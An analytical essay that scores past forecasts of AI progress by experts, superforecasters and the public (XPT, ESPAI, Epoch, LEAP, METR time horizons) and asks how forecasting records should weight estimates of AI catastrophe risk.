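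The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart over all 38 questions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made a difference more than five times as large, improving on the typical individual by about one standard deviation. Even so, the combined forecasts did not beat a simple formula that extended current trends.

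Experts' lead over forecasters on AI questions did not hold in other contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organized from 2021. Professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023, but AI experts underestimated it even more. An analyst would therefore give forecasters more weight if using Steinhardt's contests, but would favor experts if using the XPT's AI questions.

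AI researchers' forecasts from the 2016 ESPAI were better on average. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented that survey, noted that many milestones were predicted within a decade and would test the experts' reliability. Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. The median answers implied that about nine of them would be feasible by early 2023, and Levermore judged that ten were. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor.

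Someone who gave each of the 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The researchers got the overall pace about right but showed little ability to predict which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore rounded many probabilities down, which may have made the researchers look slightly worse than they were. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Levermore scored only the median answers, so an analyst can't use the result to decide which researchers deserve more weight.

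Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it above 10%.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
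| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people forecast benchmark results well but events outside the laboratory badly. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", and it did. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As Epoch AI points out, two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean, so a good record on benchmarks is weak evidence about timelines.

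### LEAP's forecasts against events in 2026

In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

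If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts under the question's rules, the Brier scores for the three dates are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. A single event settles all three forecasts, so the scores aren't independent. The event also doesn't show that 10% was the wrong answer, because some 10% forecasts should come true, and it takes many of them to tell whether this one was unlucky. Anyone who singles out the Riemann hypothesis because it was a surprise also has to count the events that LEAP's experts thought unlikely and that didn't happen.

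The proof provides some evidence about individual experts. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The outcome favors the optimists by at least five to one if both groups understood the question the same way, but they may not have. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and some people gave low answers for 2027 and 2030 only for that reason. A person who expected a proof in 2026 but no award before 2029 could have answered close to zero for 2027.

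The result is no help in choosing between experts and superforecasters, because LEAP found that experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

The same was true of the eighth-round forecasts of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. METR's result of 3.1 hours in early May already exceeded the public's forecast, and the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts could be right only if the record rose by less than 13% over the rest of the year.

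That seems very unlikely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that task lengths doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that METR's November 20 update found some abilities still improving exponentially. If the 80% record kept doubling every four months from May, it would have passed 9 hours by the date of the update and would reach about 12 by the end of the year. The median expert expected 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

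People who follow this measure closely made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, predicted in January 2026 that the longest task AI could complete with 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had raised the estimated length from about 5 hours to 12, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

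Cotra also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human completion times could move the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Tenfold increases in the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. It is therefore safer to score people on the rate of progress they expected than on an exact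 number of hours.

### From short-run accuracy to risk this century

The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had a correlation close to zero with their beliefs about each long-run risk it examined. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the participants with the best records would therefore have little systematic effect on the tournament's estimates.

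An analyst could still weight whole groups by their record on AI alone. Suppose that either the superforecasters or the experts have the right general picture of AI, and that both are equally likely at the start. Each group's weight should then be proportional to the probability it gave to what happened. Multiplying each group's four probabilities in the XPT table favors the experts by 65 to 1. But multiplying treats four tests of the same technology as independent. If together they are worth only one independent test, we take the fourth root of that ratio, which gives 2.8 to 1, and the experts get 74% of the weight.

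Different weights combine the XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, as follows:

| Weight on AI experts | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 74% (the four tests count as one) | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 98% (the four tests are independent) | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Moving from equal weights to 74% raises the mean by about a third. The calculation assumes that the group that was more accurate about benchmarks is also more accurate about extinction, and the XPT's correlations don't support that. The weighted mean also can't exceed 3%, even if both groups' estimates are too low.

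More evidence about whether superforecasters or experts forecast better will arrive in 2030, but it may be weak. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' would rise by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters' relative weight would rise by a factor of only 1.09, because both groups thought it unlikely.

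Tests over longer periods are rare. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of these could not be fully scored until 2022. Even these forecasts concerned slow-moving events with a known history, and AI catastrophe has no such history.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* announces a plan to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters and examine their views on other topics. This is worth doing, but after a year of rapid progress, many of the top-ranked forecasters will be people who always expect rapid progress. Their views on catastrophe would deserve more trust if they had also correctly predicted where progress would be slow and what harm AI would cause.

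Underestimating what AI can do is a different mistake from underestimating the damage it will cause. Suppose someone shares the median skeptic's two answers from the adversarial collaboration, a 90% chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work by 2100 and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. If they think the danger comes only from AI that capable, learning that it is certain to arrive would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 0.13%. Faster progress should change their timeline a great deal, but it gives them little reason to change their mind about the danger unless it also reveals something about how AI systems behave.

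The opposing argument is that the surprise itself is dangerous. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, organizations decide how to deploy AI using forecasts that are consistently too low, and governments plan for gradual change, so dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards do. On this view, the skeptic's 0.13% is too low because it is based on having more time to prepare. An earlier arrival matters little if researchers can make most of their safety progress only once they have powerful systems to study, but it could matter a lot if they need decades of theory or new international agreements.

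LEAP's experts seem to accept at least part of this argument. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 rises from 5% to 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. An analyst who becomes convinced that progress is rapid can therefore move toward the 10% estimate without deciding which experts to trust.
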